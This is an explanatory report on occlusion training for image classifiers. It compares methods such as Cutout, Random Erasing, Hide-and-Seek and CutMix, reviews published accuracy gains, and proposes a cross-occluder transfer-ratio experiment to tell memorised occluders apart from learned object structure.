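# Training image classifiers on occluded examples: robustness or memorised occlusion patterns?

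## What is occlusion training, and what are the competing explanations of its effect?

Occlusion training prepares image classifiers for pictures in which something hides part of the object. An image classifier is a program that takes the pixels of a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". Modern classifiers are neural networks, long chains of simple arithmetic with millions of adjustable numbers. Training adjusts those numbers on a training set of pictures labelled by people, until the network's answers mostly match the labels. Researchers then measure accuracy on a test set of pictures not used in training. Much of the work on occlusion uses CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel pictures in ten classes, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. The usual large collection is ImageNet, with about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes.

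Data augmentation alters training images in ways that don't change the correct label. A mirrored photograph of a dog is still a photograph of a dog, so mirroring gives the network more variety without further labelling. Occlusion training is a form of data augmentation in which a program covers part of a training image with an occluder (a black square, a patch of noise, a fence, another object), and the network must still produce the correct label.

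Fong and Vedaldi (2019), in *Occlusions for Effective Data Augmentation in Image Classification*, attribute the need for occlusion training to "photographer bias", photographers' tendency to put the subject in the centre and in full view. A network trained on such pictures can do well by relying on the easiest detail, such as a cat's face, and never learn to use the less obvious evidence in the cat's body. If the face is often hidden during training, that strategy stops working.

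Occlusion training raises accuracy on covered test pictures, at least when the test occluders resemble the training ones. One explanation, object-structure learning, is that the network has learned the object's parts and their arrangement, so it can recognise the object from any sufficient visible portion. The competing explanation, occluder memorisation, is that the network has learned to handle only the occluders in its training pictures. Each term covers more than one idea, and the ideas are easier to distinguish when the methods are described precisely.

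### The methods in one formula

Every method below builds a covered picture x' from an original picture x in the same way:

x' = (1 − m)·x + m·r

Here m is the mask, a grid the size of the image with a 1 at each pixel the occluder covers and a 0 elsewhere, and r is the fill that replaces the covered pixels. The multiplication runs pixel by pixel, so the formula returns the original pixel where m is 0 and the fill where m is 1. Designing a method requires choosing a mask, a fill and, less obviously, a label for the resulting image. The severity of the occlusion is the share of the object that the mask covers. Most training sets do not record where the object is, so researchers often report the share of the whole image that is covered instead.

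Cutout is one of the simplest forms of occlusion training. In *Improved Regularization of Convolutional Neural Networks with Cutout*, DeVries and Taylor (2017) centre one fixed-size square on a randomly chosen pixel, set the covered pixels to zero and keep the label. They first shift all pixel values to average zero, so the square shows the dataset's average colour. An earlier version masked the part of the image that most strongly activated the network, but they dropped this targeting because random placement worked just as well.

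Random Erasing varies the shape of the covered area. In the version that *Random Erasing Data Augmentation* (Zhong, Zheng and colleagues, 2017) used for most of its classification experiments, each image has a 50% chance of being left unchanged. Otherwise the program draws a rectangle covering between 2% and 40% of the image, with a height between 0.3 and about 3.3 times its width, and gives every covered pixel its own random value, while the label stays the same. Filling the rectangle with a single colour also helped. The average colour did about as well as random values, while black and white did somewhat worse. The paper's stated ideal is a classifier that recognises a partly hidden object from its "overall object structure", but stating this aim is not evidence that the method achieves it.

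Singh and Lee (2017), in *Hide-and-Seek*, had a different goal, which was to locate objects in images using only class labels. They divide a 224-by-224 image into 16 squares and hide each one with probability one half, drawing afresh on every pass through the training set. A dog's face might be hidden on one pass and its legs on another. The follow-up paper, also titled *Hide-and-Seek* (2018), made robustness to occlusion an explicit purpose. The 2017 paper fills hidden squares with the mean colour μ of the whole training set and explains why. The first layer of a network computes weighted sums of neighbouring pixels, and at test time nothing covers those pixels. With this fill, the sum over a hidden patch equals the expected sum over an ordinary patch, so training and test conditions agree on average, although a flat patch has none of the variation of a real one.

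With CutMix the label changes too. Yun, Han and colleagues (2019), in *CutMix*, take the fill from the same region of another training picture and mix the two labels by area. If a patch from a cat picture covers 40% of a dog picture, the target becomes 0.6 dog and 0.4 cat. Writing a for the covered share of the image, y for the original label and y_r for the label of the picture that supplied the patch, the new label is

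y' = (1 − a)·y + a·y_r

They considered the older methods wasteful because a black or noisy square gives the network nothing to learn from. The drawback for this question is that the fill now carries real information about a class.

Pasted objects come closest to everyday occlusion. The mask is the outline of an object cut from another photograph, the fill is that object's own pixels, and the label remains that of the object behind. Kortylewski, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Combining Compositional Models and Deep Networks For Robust Object Classification under Occlusion*, tested on vehicles partly covered by pasted objects from outside the classes the network had to tell apart. A 2026 preprint, *Exposure to naturalistic occlusion promotes generalized, human-like robustness in deep neural networks*, describes networks trained with pasted objects as occluders and others trained with geometric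 shapes.

### How much is there to memorise?

On CIFAR-10, DeVries and Taylor settled on a square of 16 by 16 pixels, which hides at most 25% of the 32-by-32 image. It often hides less, because its centre may fall on any pixel, leaving part of the square outside the image when it is near an edge. Only 289 of the 1,024 possible centres keep the whole square inside. A square centred on a corner hides as little as 6%, and the average is about 19%. DeVries and Taylor found this overhang critical to good performance, probably because the network needs some training images that are mostly visible.

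So the occluders are 1,024 placements of one shape in one colour. Training passes over 50,000 pictures 200 times, for ten million presentations in total, so each placement appears nearly 10,000 times. A network with tens of millions of parameters has ample opportunity to learn what the square looks like in every position. But each photograph appears with at most 200 of the 1,024 placements, so most pairings of occluder and photograph never occur in training.

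However, a network could learn a general rule for the occlusions instead of storing each mask, so the number of possible masks can be misleading. Hide-and-Seek has 65,536 possible masks, because each of its sixteen squares is either hidden or visible, and Random Erasing almost never repeats a noise pattern. Yet a short rule describes each family, "flat squares on a grid" for the first and "a rectangle of static" for the second. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) suggests that such rules are easy to learn. The team replaced scattered pixels in CIFAR-10 pictures with one fixed value and trained a small network, with only three convolutional layers (layers that scan the image with small filters), to mark the replaced pixels. The network made almost no mistakes, and a solid square should be even easier to detect.

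### What "memorising the occlusion patterns" could mean

The most natural explanation is that the network learns to detect the familiar occluder, such as a flat square or a patch of static, ignore that region and classify from the rest. It would have no such detector for another kind of occluder, and would treat it as part of the object. This report calls this explanation occluder memorisation. Sáez Trigueros, Meng and Hartnett (2017), in *Enhancing Convolutional Neural Networks for Face Recognition with Occlusion Maps*, argued early on that a network trained only on faces occluded by a black patch should cope with black patches but fail on patches of another intensity. They gave this as a reason for varying the brightness and noise of their own occluders, but did not test it separately.

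Work on image noise provides a close precedent. Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, trained a network on pictures with salt-and-pepper noise (random pixels turned black or white) and tested it on uniform noise, which looks much the same to a person. Its accuracy was at chance. Networks trained on uniform noise beat human observers on it, so the noise was not too difficult to learn. The result applies to occlusion only by analogy, because this noise is spread over the whole picture, but it shows that a network can learn to handle one kind of corruption without generalising to a similar one.

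A network can also become familiar with how an occluder looks but not with where it appears. Kortylewski and colleagues trained a standard network on handwritten digits whose occluders appeared only in the right half of the image. When white boxes covered 20–40% of a test digit, accuracy was 97.5% with the boxes on the right and 76.2% with the boxes on the left. The boxes looked the same on both sides, and only their position differed.

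A different explanation is that the network uses the occluder as a clue to the class. This would be a shortcut, which *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines as a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under harder conditions. The network can use this shortcut only if occluder and label are correlated. In a toy example from Rong and colleagues, the task is to say whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture, and the mask always covers the object, so the mask's position reveals the answer. They found the same leak in real data. They took masks marking the pixels that mattered most to a classifier's decision and trained a second network on the masks alone. It reached almost 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 85% for a network given the full images.

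Those masks depended on the content of the picture. Cutout, Random Erasing and Hide-and-Seek draw theirs at random, independently of the picture and its label, so the occluder and label share no mutual information (I(m, r; y) = 0). A classifier given only the occluder could do no better than chance, which is 10% on CIFAR-10. With these methods, the classifier therefore cannot use the occluder as a clue to the label. It may be able to when a method chooses masks based on the picture's content, as the early version of Cutout did, or when certain pasted objects tend to accompany certain classes. A mask cut to the object's outline also leaks information about the label, because it leaves a silhouette. *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022) found that blacking out sunglasses or obelisks in this way reduced accuracy much less than using a masking method designed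 to rely less on the mask's shape.

Randomising the masks seems to fix the problem where it arises. In an experiment from *Information-Bottleneck Approach to Salient Region Discovery* (2019), a system that chose its own masks learned to encode which digit was in a picture through its choice of which of four solid rectangles to leave visible, often without showing the digit itself. Adding random patches to the masks at test time cut accuracy on some digits to about 33%. When random patches were also used in training, average accuracy stayed above 93% for every digit.

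"Memorisation" has yet another meaning in machine learning, the memorisation of particular training images. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, measure it for a training image i as a difference of two probabilities:

mem(i) = Pr(correct on i, with i in the training set) − Pr(correct on i, with i left out)

An ordinary photograph of a chair scores near zero, because a network can learn to classify it correctly from the other chairs. A bizarre or mislabelled chair scores high. *Anatomy of a failure* (2026) still uses this definition. To estimate the score, Feldman and Zhang trained 2,000 networks on random 70% portions of ImageNet and compared the networks trained with a given image to those trained without it. About 32% of the images scored 0.3 or more. Removing them all lowered test accuracy by 3.4 points, compared with 2.6 points for an equally large random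 set, so this kind of memorisation is common and even useful.

Memorisation of training images is nonetheless a poor explanation of the gains from occlusion training. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) showed that networks can fit randomly assigned labels perfectly. But when Attri and Guth trained 20 networks on the same random labels for CIFAR-10 in *Memorization in image classification* (2026), accuracy on new images was near chance, and the networks contradicted one another more confidently as training went on. Merely storing training images does not help a network classify photographs outside the training set, which researchers use to measure the occlusion gains. Augmentation complicates this slightly. *The Curious Case of Benign Memorization* (2022) found that networks trained on random labels with augmented images still learn useful features in all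 but their last layers, so a network can memorise images and learn something general at the same time.

### What "learning the structure" could mean

The rival explanation should also be split in two, and Singh and Lee's dog example illustrates one half. A network that has had to recognise dogs with the face hidden will have learned to use the legs and tail, so its evidence comes from many parts of the dog. It can do this without learning that the tail belongs at the opposite end from the face.

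Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built networks that cannot register such things. Their BagNets score each small patch of the picture separately for every class and then average the scores:

score(class) = average over all patches of evidence(patch, class)

Shuffling the patches doesn't change the average. Brendel and Bethge point out that five loose wheels would give such a model more evidence for "bicycle" than a normal photograph of one. Yet with patches of 33 by 33 pixels, the right label was among the model's top five guesses for 87.6% of ImageNet test images. Some ordinary networks behave partly like BagNets. The accuracy of VGG-16, a widely used network from 2014, fell from 90.1% to 79.4% when images were scrambled to keep their local texture but lose their overall shape, a change that made them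 much harder for people to recognise.

If an occluder covers a quarter of a BagNet's input image, about a quarter of the terms in the average lose their content. The correct class still scores highest if the fill carries little evidence for any class and the remaining evidence is well spread. This holds whether the occluder is a black square, a grey disc or a strip of static, and whether or not the network was trained on it. **A network could therefore handle new occluders without any knowledge of object structure.** Success on unseen occluders is evidence against occluder memorisation, but it does not establish that the network has learned object structure. This strategy should fail when the occluder carries evidence for another class. For example, a wheel pasted over a dog adds to the score for "bicycle", and a plain average cannot discard it.

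A classifier could discount an occluder if it knew how an object's parts are arranged. The compositional model of Kortylewski and colleagues encodes this knowledge explicitly. It groups a network's internal features into a dictionary of recurring parts and records how probable each part is at each position for each class, with separate versions for different viewpoints. At every position in a new picture, it compares how well the class model and a general model of clutter fit, and a position that fits clutter better does not count against the class. The model treats the wheel on the dog as clutter because dogs do not have wheels there, and it needs no occluded pictures in training to do so. Finding out whether an ordinary network learns anything similar from occlusion training requires a test of arrangement. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision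 Models (2025)* provides one, with 72 pairs of images in which the same pieces are arranged differently to form different animals.

There are other possible explanations. *Exposure to naturalistic occlusion* suggests that people become robust to occlusion by learning to disentangle natural objects from one another, which goes beyond recognising them from partial views. A network could likewise get better at finding the boundaries between objects without learning much about the layout of either object. *Compositional Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) makes a related distinction between features that stay the same under occlusion and a process that locates the occluder and discards it. Occluder memorisation is a narrow form of the second process that works only on occluders from training, while a general form would work on any occluder. Covering parts of images may also simply reduce overfitting,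 which would improve the classifier generally for reasons that have little to do with occlusion.

A real network may well do several of these things at once. Taken separately, they predict different results on three kinds of test, all using new photographs. Matched tests use occluders from the same family as those in training, unseen-occluder tests use a family absent from training, and clean tests add no occluder. The predictions in the last two rows are almost the same, so these tests alone cannot distinguish spread-out evidence from knowledge of arrangement.

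| What the network has learned | Matched test | Unseen occluders | Clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| To discount the familiar occluder | Large gain | Little or no gain | Little change |
| To use the occluder as a clue to the class | Gain, if the test keeps the same pairing of occluder and label | No gain, or a loss | Possible loss, since the clue is missing |
| Particular training images | Little or no gain | Little or no gain | Little gain, except on near-copies of rare training images |
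| To spread its evidence over many local features | Gain | Gain, unless the occluder resembles another class | Small gain possible |
| The arrangement of the object's parts | Gain | Gain, even when the occluder resembles another class, while enough parts show | Small gain possible |

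## How much accuracy do occluded training images add?

In published studies, training on occluded images raised accuracy on occluded test images by about 4 to more than 20 percentage points. The gain depends on the network, the severity of the occlusion and how closely the test occluders resemble the training ones. In many of these studies, the same program occluded the training and test images, so the networks were tested on the kind of occlusion they had trained on.

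### Tests that repeat the training occluders

*Mitigation of Effects of Occlusion on Object Recognition with Deep Neural Networks* (Chandler and Mingolla, 2016) used greyscale photographs of toy animals, human figures, aeroplanes, trucks and cars. The occluders were bars, blobs or scattered pixels, all filled with random black and white dots. One small network trained on 24,300 clean stereo pairs. Another trained on 243,000 pairs made from the same photographs, about three quarters of them with occluders. The test images showed different toys, but their occluders were generated by the same procedure as those in the training images.

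Without occlusion training, accuracy fell quickly towards 20%, the accuracy expected from guessing among five classes. Occlusion training slowed the decline, but at the highest severities the network still did only slightly better than guessing.

The network trained on occluded pictures failed in this way even though enough of each toy was still visible to identify it. The evidence is a test in which Chandler and Mingolla painted over the occluders, in both training and test pictures, with colours spread inwards from the visible pixels around them. A network of the same design then did nearly as well with more than 81% of the pixels covered as with none covered. Blacking out the occluders gave no improvement, even though the program had their exact locations. The network had only one convolutional layer, so a larger one might have done better.

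A much larger network shows a similar pattern. In *OASIC*, Gijzen, Burghouts and Pelt (2026) further trained, or fine-tuned, DINOv2, a vision model pretrained on a huge collection of unlabelled photographs, to tell 196 types of car apart. They covered up to 90% of the picture with foliage, smoke or rubble and summarised accuracy across all severities as the area under a curve. Their own method finds the occluder, paints it grey and picks a network trained for roughly that severity of occlusion. It scored 23.7 points above a network fine-tuned on clean pictures and 18.5 above one trained with vegetation occluders, so training on vegetation added only about 5 points.

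Gijzen and colleagues also found that networks trained with grey occluders up to a given severity did best on test images near that severity. No network was best at every severity, so training can fit a network to an amount of occlusion as well as to a kind of occluder.

Gains were larger in face recognition. Sáez Trigueros and colleagues trained with the patches of varying brightness and noise described earlier, placing them more often where covering the face caused the most errors, mainly around its centre. They tested the network by moving a patch across every position on 1,000 faces that it identified correctly when uncovered. When the patch covered 16% of the image, training with patches of that size raised average accuracy from 76.2% to 93.5%. Placing the training patches at random gave 92.6%, so targeting added less than a percentage point. Training with patches a quarter as large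 still raised accuracy on the large ones to 88.9%.

These patches matched the training ones in size and shape, but Sáez Trigueros and colleagues also tested the networks on photographs of people wearing real sunglasses and scarves. Every network trained with noisy rectangles beat the original network on these photographs, most clearly when the system had to keep false matches rare. This is some evidence that the benefit extends beyond the occluders used in training, but it does not show that the varied fills caused the improvement.

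### Adding an occluder's effect to the features

Cen, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Feature Augmentation for Occluded Image Classification*, add the effect of an occluder inside the network instead of covering every training picture. Just before its last layer, a classifier has reduced the picture to a feature vector, a list of numbers from which that layer computes the class scores. Write f(x) for the feature vector of a clean picture x, and f(x'ₖ) for that of the same picture under occlusion pattern k, which means one occluder at one size and position. The difference between them is the occluder's effect on the features:

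dₖ = f(x'ₖ) − f(x)

Cen and colleagues observed that the differences for one pattern mostly lie close together, even when the pictures belong to different classes. A difference measured on a picture of a flower can therefore approximate what the same occluder would do to a picture of a dog. During fine-tuning, they add it to the feature vector of another clean picture z:

v = f(z) + β·dₖ

The network must then classify v as whatever z shows. The weight β controls the strength of the added effect and was set to 1. About 90% of the training vectors received this addition. The method needs only a small set of paired clean and occluded images, and the trained network runs as usual, without an occlusion detector.

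The ImageNet experiments used 30 occluders cut from photographs, each at two sizes (10% and 20% of the image) and four positions, giving 240 patterns. The same 240 patterns covered the test pictures. After fine-tuning on clean pictures, a ResNet50, a widely used 50-layer network, reached 39.98% accuracy on the covered ones. Adding feature differences, measured on pictures from classes outside the test, raised accuracy by 11.21 points to 51.19%.

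In another comparison, the training set contained some occluded pictures. Ordinary fine-tuning on it gave 45.96% accuracy, and adding the feature differences gave 55.10%, a gain of 9.14 points. But the set contained little occlusion, with 12,000 occluded pictures among more than a million clean ones, all from only ten of the 900 classes. Pasting the 30 occluders over training pictures of every class would have made a more demanding comparison, and one closer to what occlusion training usually means. The advantage of the feature differences also depended on the network. With VGG16, the occluded pictures alone raised accuracy from 34.80% to 46.72%, while the feature differences alone raised it to only 39.48%.

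Limiting the occluded pictures to a few classes may also have created the shortcut described earlier, in which the occluder becomes a clue to the label. Cen and colleagues' experiment on faces gives some reason to suspect this. The training set covered 100 people, but only ten of them appeared with sunglasses or scarves, so a network could learn to use either as evidence for those ten. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 72.1% on faces with sunglasses, compared with 98.0% with feature differences. But it reached 96.9% on faces with scarves, where the same argument should apply, so the shortcut is at best part of the explanation.

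Two further experiments loosened the match:

- **New positions and sizes.** On Caltech-101, a smaller collection of about a hundred object classes, the test used 24 patterns made from three occluders. Average accuracy on covered pictures was 43.4% without the method and 65.6% with differences from all 24 patterns. Differences from the three occluders at the centre of the picture, at the larger size only, gave 64.5%. The network hardly needed to have met the other positions.
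- **New occluders of familiar kinds.** On ImageNet, the team measured differences with ten of the occluders and tested on the other twenty, which came from the same ten categories of object. The gain over ordinary fine-tuning was 3.87 points, compared with 9.14 when the occluders were identical.

The smaller gain on new occluders suggests that much of the benefit was specific to the occluders seen in training, although the network also had fewer of them to learn from.

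### Gains without blanked-out training images

CutMix fills the covered region with part of another photograph, so its training images have no blanked-out regions. Yun and colleagues compared it with Cutout on ImageNet, using Cutout squares 112 pixels wide on pictures 224 pixels wide. In the centre test, they blanked out a square in the middle of each test picture. In the boundary test, they blanked out everything except that square. In both tests, they varied the square's width from zero to the full width of the picture.

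The centre test closely matches Cutout's training, since both use a blank square. CutMix pastes in part of another image instead, yet it made the network almost as robust as Cutout did, and both methods produced large gains in both tests. Training on blank squares is therefore not necessary for the gain. But CutMix does train the network on rectangular masks of every size. Its mixed labels also require the network to recognise the pasted object from a rectangle alone, as the boundary test does. A network that merely spreads its evidence over many local features, as a BagNet does, should also be robust to blank regions.

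*AugRmixAT* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2022) tested classifiers on CIFAR-10 pictures partly covered by blocks. When the blocks were blank, training with CutMix raised accuracy from 77.6% to 91.0%. When the blocks came from pictures of other objects, which is much closer to CutMix's own training, accuracy rose from 76.4% to 92.6%, but here an answer counted as correct if the true class was among the top two. The different scoring rules prevent an exact comparison, but the gain on blank blocks was not much smaller.

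The same team's results on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, are evidence that reduced overfitting does not fully explain CutMix's gains. *RandoMix* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2022) compared CutMix with Mixup, which blends two whole images and their labels in the same proportion. Both methods raised clean accuracy from 80.7% to about 82.5%. On images with blank blocks, CutMix raised accuracy from 57.5% to 66.6%, while Mixup lowered it to 56.6%. The network must therefore learn something from replaced regions that it does not learn from blended images.

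The shape of the test blocks did not explain the results either. FMix, which mixes pictures along irregular blobs instead of rectangles, reached 71.0%. ResizeMix, which shrinks one picture and pastes it whole onto another, reached 72.7%.

How much of the accuracy gain is specific to occluded images seems to vary by dataset. *MergeMix* (2025) reports accuracy with 0% to 90% of the image covered for vision transformers, networks that process a picture as a sequence of small patches. On ImageNet, CutMix added 4.7 points with nothing covered, 5.0 at 50% and 5.6 at 90%, so nearly all of the gain at 50% was already present on clean pictures. On CIFAR-100, a smaller transformer gained 12.9 points with nothing covered, 18.8 at 50% and 26.6 at 70%, a substantial extra benefit under occlusion. *TdAttenMix* (2025), which describes another mixing method, also reports higher ImageNet accuracy than standard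 training at every severity tested, whether the missing patches came from the object, the background or random positions.

### Does clean accuracy suffer?

A network trained partly on occluded images might be less accurate on unoccluded ones, so the table shows the change in accuracy on both.

| Study | Training | Test occluders | Accuracy when covered | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cen and colleagues, Caltech-101 | Some occluded pictures from ten classes | Same patterns | 40.5% → 58.7% | 91.9% → 90.1% |
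| Cen and colleagues, ImageNet | Some occluded pictures from ten classes | Same patterns | 40.0% → 46.0% | 74.7% → 74.4% |
| Cen and colleagues, ImageNet | Feature differences | Same patterns | 40.0% → 51.2% | 74.7% → 74.7% |
| Liu and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | CutMix | Blank blocks | 77.6% → 91.0% | 96.1% → 96.9% |
| Liu and colleagues, CIFAR-100 | CutMix | Blank blocks | 57.5% → 66.6% | 80.7% → 82.5% |

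Clean accuracy also fell in Chandler and Mingolla's small network. In experiments by Sáez Trigueros and colleagues, accuracy on a standard set of mostly uncovered faces went from 97.3% to 97.7% with medium-sized training patches and to 97.2% with the largest, differences too small to mean much. Clean accuracy does not measure performance on noisy pictures, though, and in the CIFAR-10 experiments CutMix raised the error rate on pictures with Gaussian noise (random variation added to every pixel) from 53% to 79%.

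Researchers had often found that training on occluded pictures did not improve accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures. Fong and Vedaldi rejected the obvious explanation, that few test pictures contain occlusion and so the test rarely requires the skill being taught. They did so after changing how the occluded pictures entered training. A network learns from one batch of pictures at a time, adjusting its weights after each batch. Fong and Vedaldi put a covered and a clean copy of every picture in the same batch.

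When each picture appeared in a batch both covered and clean, Hide-and-Seek masks raised a ResNet50's accuracy on clean images from 76.40% to 77.02%. The best of 15 Cutout settings, each run once, reached 77.25%. Duplicating the pictures without covering them left accuracy at 76.40%, so the extra copies alone did not produce the gain. When each picture appeared only once per batch, either covered or clean, the networks mostly did worse than the baseline, even with half the pictures clean.

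Fong and Vedaldi did not establish why the shared batch matters. Perhaps an adjustment computed from both versions favours features that work for both. In further comparisons, they cropped and flipped the copies in a batch independently. Without any occluders, the network reached 77.27% accuracy with two copies and 77.71% with four. Adding Cutout raised these figures to 77.50% and 77.82%, a gain of only 0.1 to 0.2 points. Most of the improvement therefore came from showing several versions of a picture together.

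Still, the occluders did not reduce the larger network's accuracy on full pictures. With four copies, it reached 77.75% after training only on pictures with Cutout applied. Smaller networks did lose some accuracy. AlexNet, an eight-layer network from 2012, fell from 57.34% to 56.59% when an average of half of each picture was hidden during training, which is consistent with the loss in Chandler and Mingolla's small network. However, Fong and Vedaldi tested only on uncovered pictures, so their results do not show how much accuracy improved on occluded ones.

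Several copies per batch are not always necessary. Ordinary Cutout raised the clean accuracy of Yun and colleagues' ResNet-50 on ImageNet from 76.3% to 77.1%. They trained for 300 passes through the dataset, compared with Fong and Vedaldi's 100, and noted that such methods need longer training. On CIFAR-100, though, Cutout alone slightly lowered their network's accuracy, to 83.5%.

### Why matched gains fit both explanations

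Cen and colleagues' method shows how a network can gain a lot of accuracy on a matched test without learning much about objects. They designed it to model the occluder because, they argued, this takes far fewer examples than modelling all the ways a partly hidden object can look. A network that has learned how 30 particular occluders change its features should do well when the same 30 appear in the test.

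A classifier that had learned object structure would also do well on that test, because most of each object is still visible, so even a gain of 20 points does not favour either explanation.

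## What experiment would separate the explanations?

The two explanations, that the network memorises occluders or that it learns object structure, predict different results when the occluder changes between training and testing. The basic experiment therefore needs several families of occluder, such as black squares, noise patches, fences and pasted objects. Researchers train one copy of the same network on each family and one more on clean pictures, then test every copy on every family. The results form a grid with a row for each training family and a column for each test family. Cells on the diagonal show results on the occluders used in training, and all the others show results on unseen occluders.

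Geirhos and colleagues built a grid like this for image distortions such as noise and blur. *Exposure to naturalistic occlusion promotes generalized, human-like robustness in deep neural networks* applies the same idea to geometric shapes and objects cut from photographs.

### The transfer ratio

Some occluders are harder than others, so accuracies in different columns of the grid are not directly comparable. A transfer ratio puts them on one scale. Write A(i, j) for the accuracy on occluder family j after training on family i, and A(0, j) for the accuracy on family j after training only on clean pictures. The ratio is the gain on j from training on i, divided by the gain on j from training on j itself:

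T(i → j) = [A(i, j) − A(0, j)] / [A(j, j) − A(0, j)]

The accuracies in this table are invented to show the arithmetic.

| Training occluders | Accuracy on black squares | Accuracy on leaves |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 50% |
| Black squares | 85% | 65% |
| Leaves | 80% | 80% |

Training on squares raises accuracy on leaves by 15 points, from 50% to 65%. Training on leaves raises it by 30 points, so T(squares → leaves) is 15/30, or 0.5. Accuracy on squares rises by 20 points after training on leaves and by 25 after training on squares, so T(leaves → squares) is 0.8. The experiment has to measure both directions because transfer can differ between them.

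A ratio near 0 would mean that training on squares did almost nothing for recognition behind leaves. Occluder memorisation predicts this, but a network that relies on many local features could also score near 0 if the leaves resemble one of the classes. A ratio near 1 would rule out narrow memorisation for that pair of families, provided the two differ. It would not show that the network had learned object structure, because a network like a BagNet could also reach 1. The simplest reading of a ratio of 0.5 is that half of the matched gain is general and half is specific to leaves.

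Research on adversarial distortions, which an attacker computes to make a network fail, offers a precedent. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, divide a network's accuracy under a distortion by the best accuracy of a reference network trained against that distortion. They add up the accuracies at six strengths before dividing, because a single strength can mislead. One of their networks seemed to resist an unfamiliar kind of warping when it was weak but failed when it was strong.

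Their score doesn't subtract a baseline. With the invented figures above, the network trained on squares would score 65/80, or 81%, on leaves, but the network with no occlusion training would already score 63%. The transfer ratio corrects for this baseline. However, it becomes unstable when the matched gain is small, so researchers should always report the underlying accuracies too.

### What happened when researchers tried this with noise

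Geirhos and colleagues trained nine networks from scratch, one on ordinary colour photographs and each of the others on a single distortion. Apart from the failure to generalise between salt-and-pepper and uniform noise described earlier, training on one distortion sometimes slightly improved performance on others and sometimes reduced it.

Training on a wider range of distortions barely helped. Two further networks were each trained on every distortion except one of the two noise types. Their accuracy on the omitted noise was about 11–14%, compared with roughly 6% for guessing among the 16 classes and over 70% for a network trained on that noise. With chance as the baseline, the transfer ratio is at most about 0.12.

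Jang, McCormack and Tong (2021), in *Noise-trained deep neural networks effectively predict human vision and its neural responses*, got a more encouraging result. They started from VGG-19, a 19-layer network already trained on ImageNet, and continued its training on 16 classes with a mixture of clean and noisy pictures. A noisy picture was a blend of an object picture x and a noise image r:

x' = w·x + (1 − w)·r

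Blending a picture with noise follows the same formula as covering it, with the same partial mask at every pixel. In the transfer experiment the picture's weight, w, was 0.2, so noise made up 80% of the blend. One network trained with Gaussian noise, in which every pixel gets an independent random value from a bell curve, generalised well to salt-and-pepper noise. Salt-and-pepper noise is itself a kind of occlusion, since it replaces scattered pixels with black or white.

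The transfer was selective, however. Jang and colleagues also used a cloud-like noise with the same balance of coarse and fine detail as natural photographs. Training on either noise alone helped mainly with that noise. Training on the cloud-like noise also improved recognition of pictures without coarse detail, but somewhat worsened recognition of blurred ones. A network trained on both noises and all 1,000 ImageNet classes did better than the standard network on 102 photographs of vehicles in bad weather and matched it on 102 clear ones.

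*Noise increases the correspondence between artificial and human vision* (Thompson, 2021), a commentary on the study, calls these experiments "less well suited" to the question of generalisation because they covered only two types of noise. That seems fair, since training on two types gives only two pairings in which the training and test noise differ, and transfer was poor in both. Transfer was good to salt-and-pepper noise, which appeared only in testing, but Jang and colleagues had no network trained on it for comparison, so nobody can calculate a transfer ratio from their experiment.

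### Why the noise results differ

Jang and colleagues point out that Geirhos and colleagues used the same object images for training and testing. This could have inflated the matched accuracies, but it shouldn't have pushed the unmatched ones down to chance.

Severity is a better candidate. Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, describe the earlier noise as "vastly" more severe than their own. They fine-tuned a ResNet50 with Gaussian noise added to half the images in each batch, then tested it on ImageNet-C, a benchmark of 15 corruptions. Accuracy on the non-noise corruptions (blur, weather and digital effects) rose from 42.3% to 47.1%, while accuracy on clean images fell only from 76.1% to 75.9%. The best noise level had a standard deviation of about 0.5, with pixel values from 0 to 1. A mixture of milder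 levels gave only 45.2% on the non-noise corruptions.

But severity cannot be the whole explanation, because Jang and colleagues also used extreme noise. Their method and that of Rusak and colleagues both start with a network that has already learned from clean photographs, and keep showing it clean ones during noise training. Rusak and colleagues draw a similar contrast with another study, which trained from scratch with noise in every picture and found little benefit. A network trained only on noisy pictures may learn features that work only in that noise, and including clean pictures leaves less room for such features.

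This is plausible, but the studies differ in too many other ways to confirm it. They used different architectures and noise pairs. Geirhos and colleagues reported their grid at one intermediate difficulty per distortion, while Jang and colleagues measured accuracy across a range of levels, which can reveal a modest improvement that a single level would miss.

Parde, Zhao and Tong (2026) present more evidence on severity in *Better Models Through Worse Images*. They trained AlexNet and VGG-19 on images with blur, noise or simulated weather (snow, fog and rain), then compared how well the networks tolerated blur and noise. Blur training gave the broadest gains, improving tolerance of both. Noise training helped a great deal with noise and modestly with blur, and weather training helped noticeably less.

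Parde and colleagues attribute the weak result for weather-trained networks to the mildness of the weather distortions. They found that networks trained on milder noise were only about as robust as the weather-trained ones. This comparison is persuasive because it varies severity within one family of distortions. The comparison between families is weaker because the blur and noise networks were each tested on the kind of distortion they were trained on, while the weather networks were not.

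More severe training does not always transfer better, though. When Jang and colleagues reduced the object's share of the blend to 10%, the task became too hard and learning suffered. Kang and colleagues trained networks against an attack that limits how far any single pixel may change. As they raised the limit from 1 to 32, the score on that attack rose from 46.4 to 88.1. The average score on six unseen attacks rose from 30.7 to 42.3 at a limit of 4, then fell to 31.8. Transfer from occlusion training may well also peak at an intermediate severity, in which case a low transfer ratio could simply mean that the training occluders were too small or too large.

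### What the experiment must hold equal

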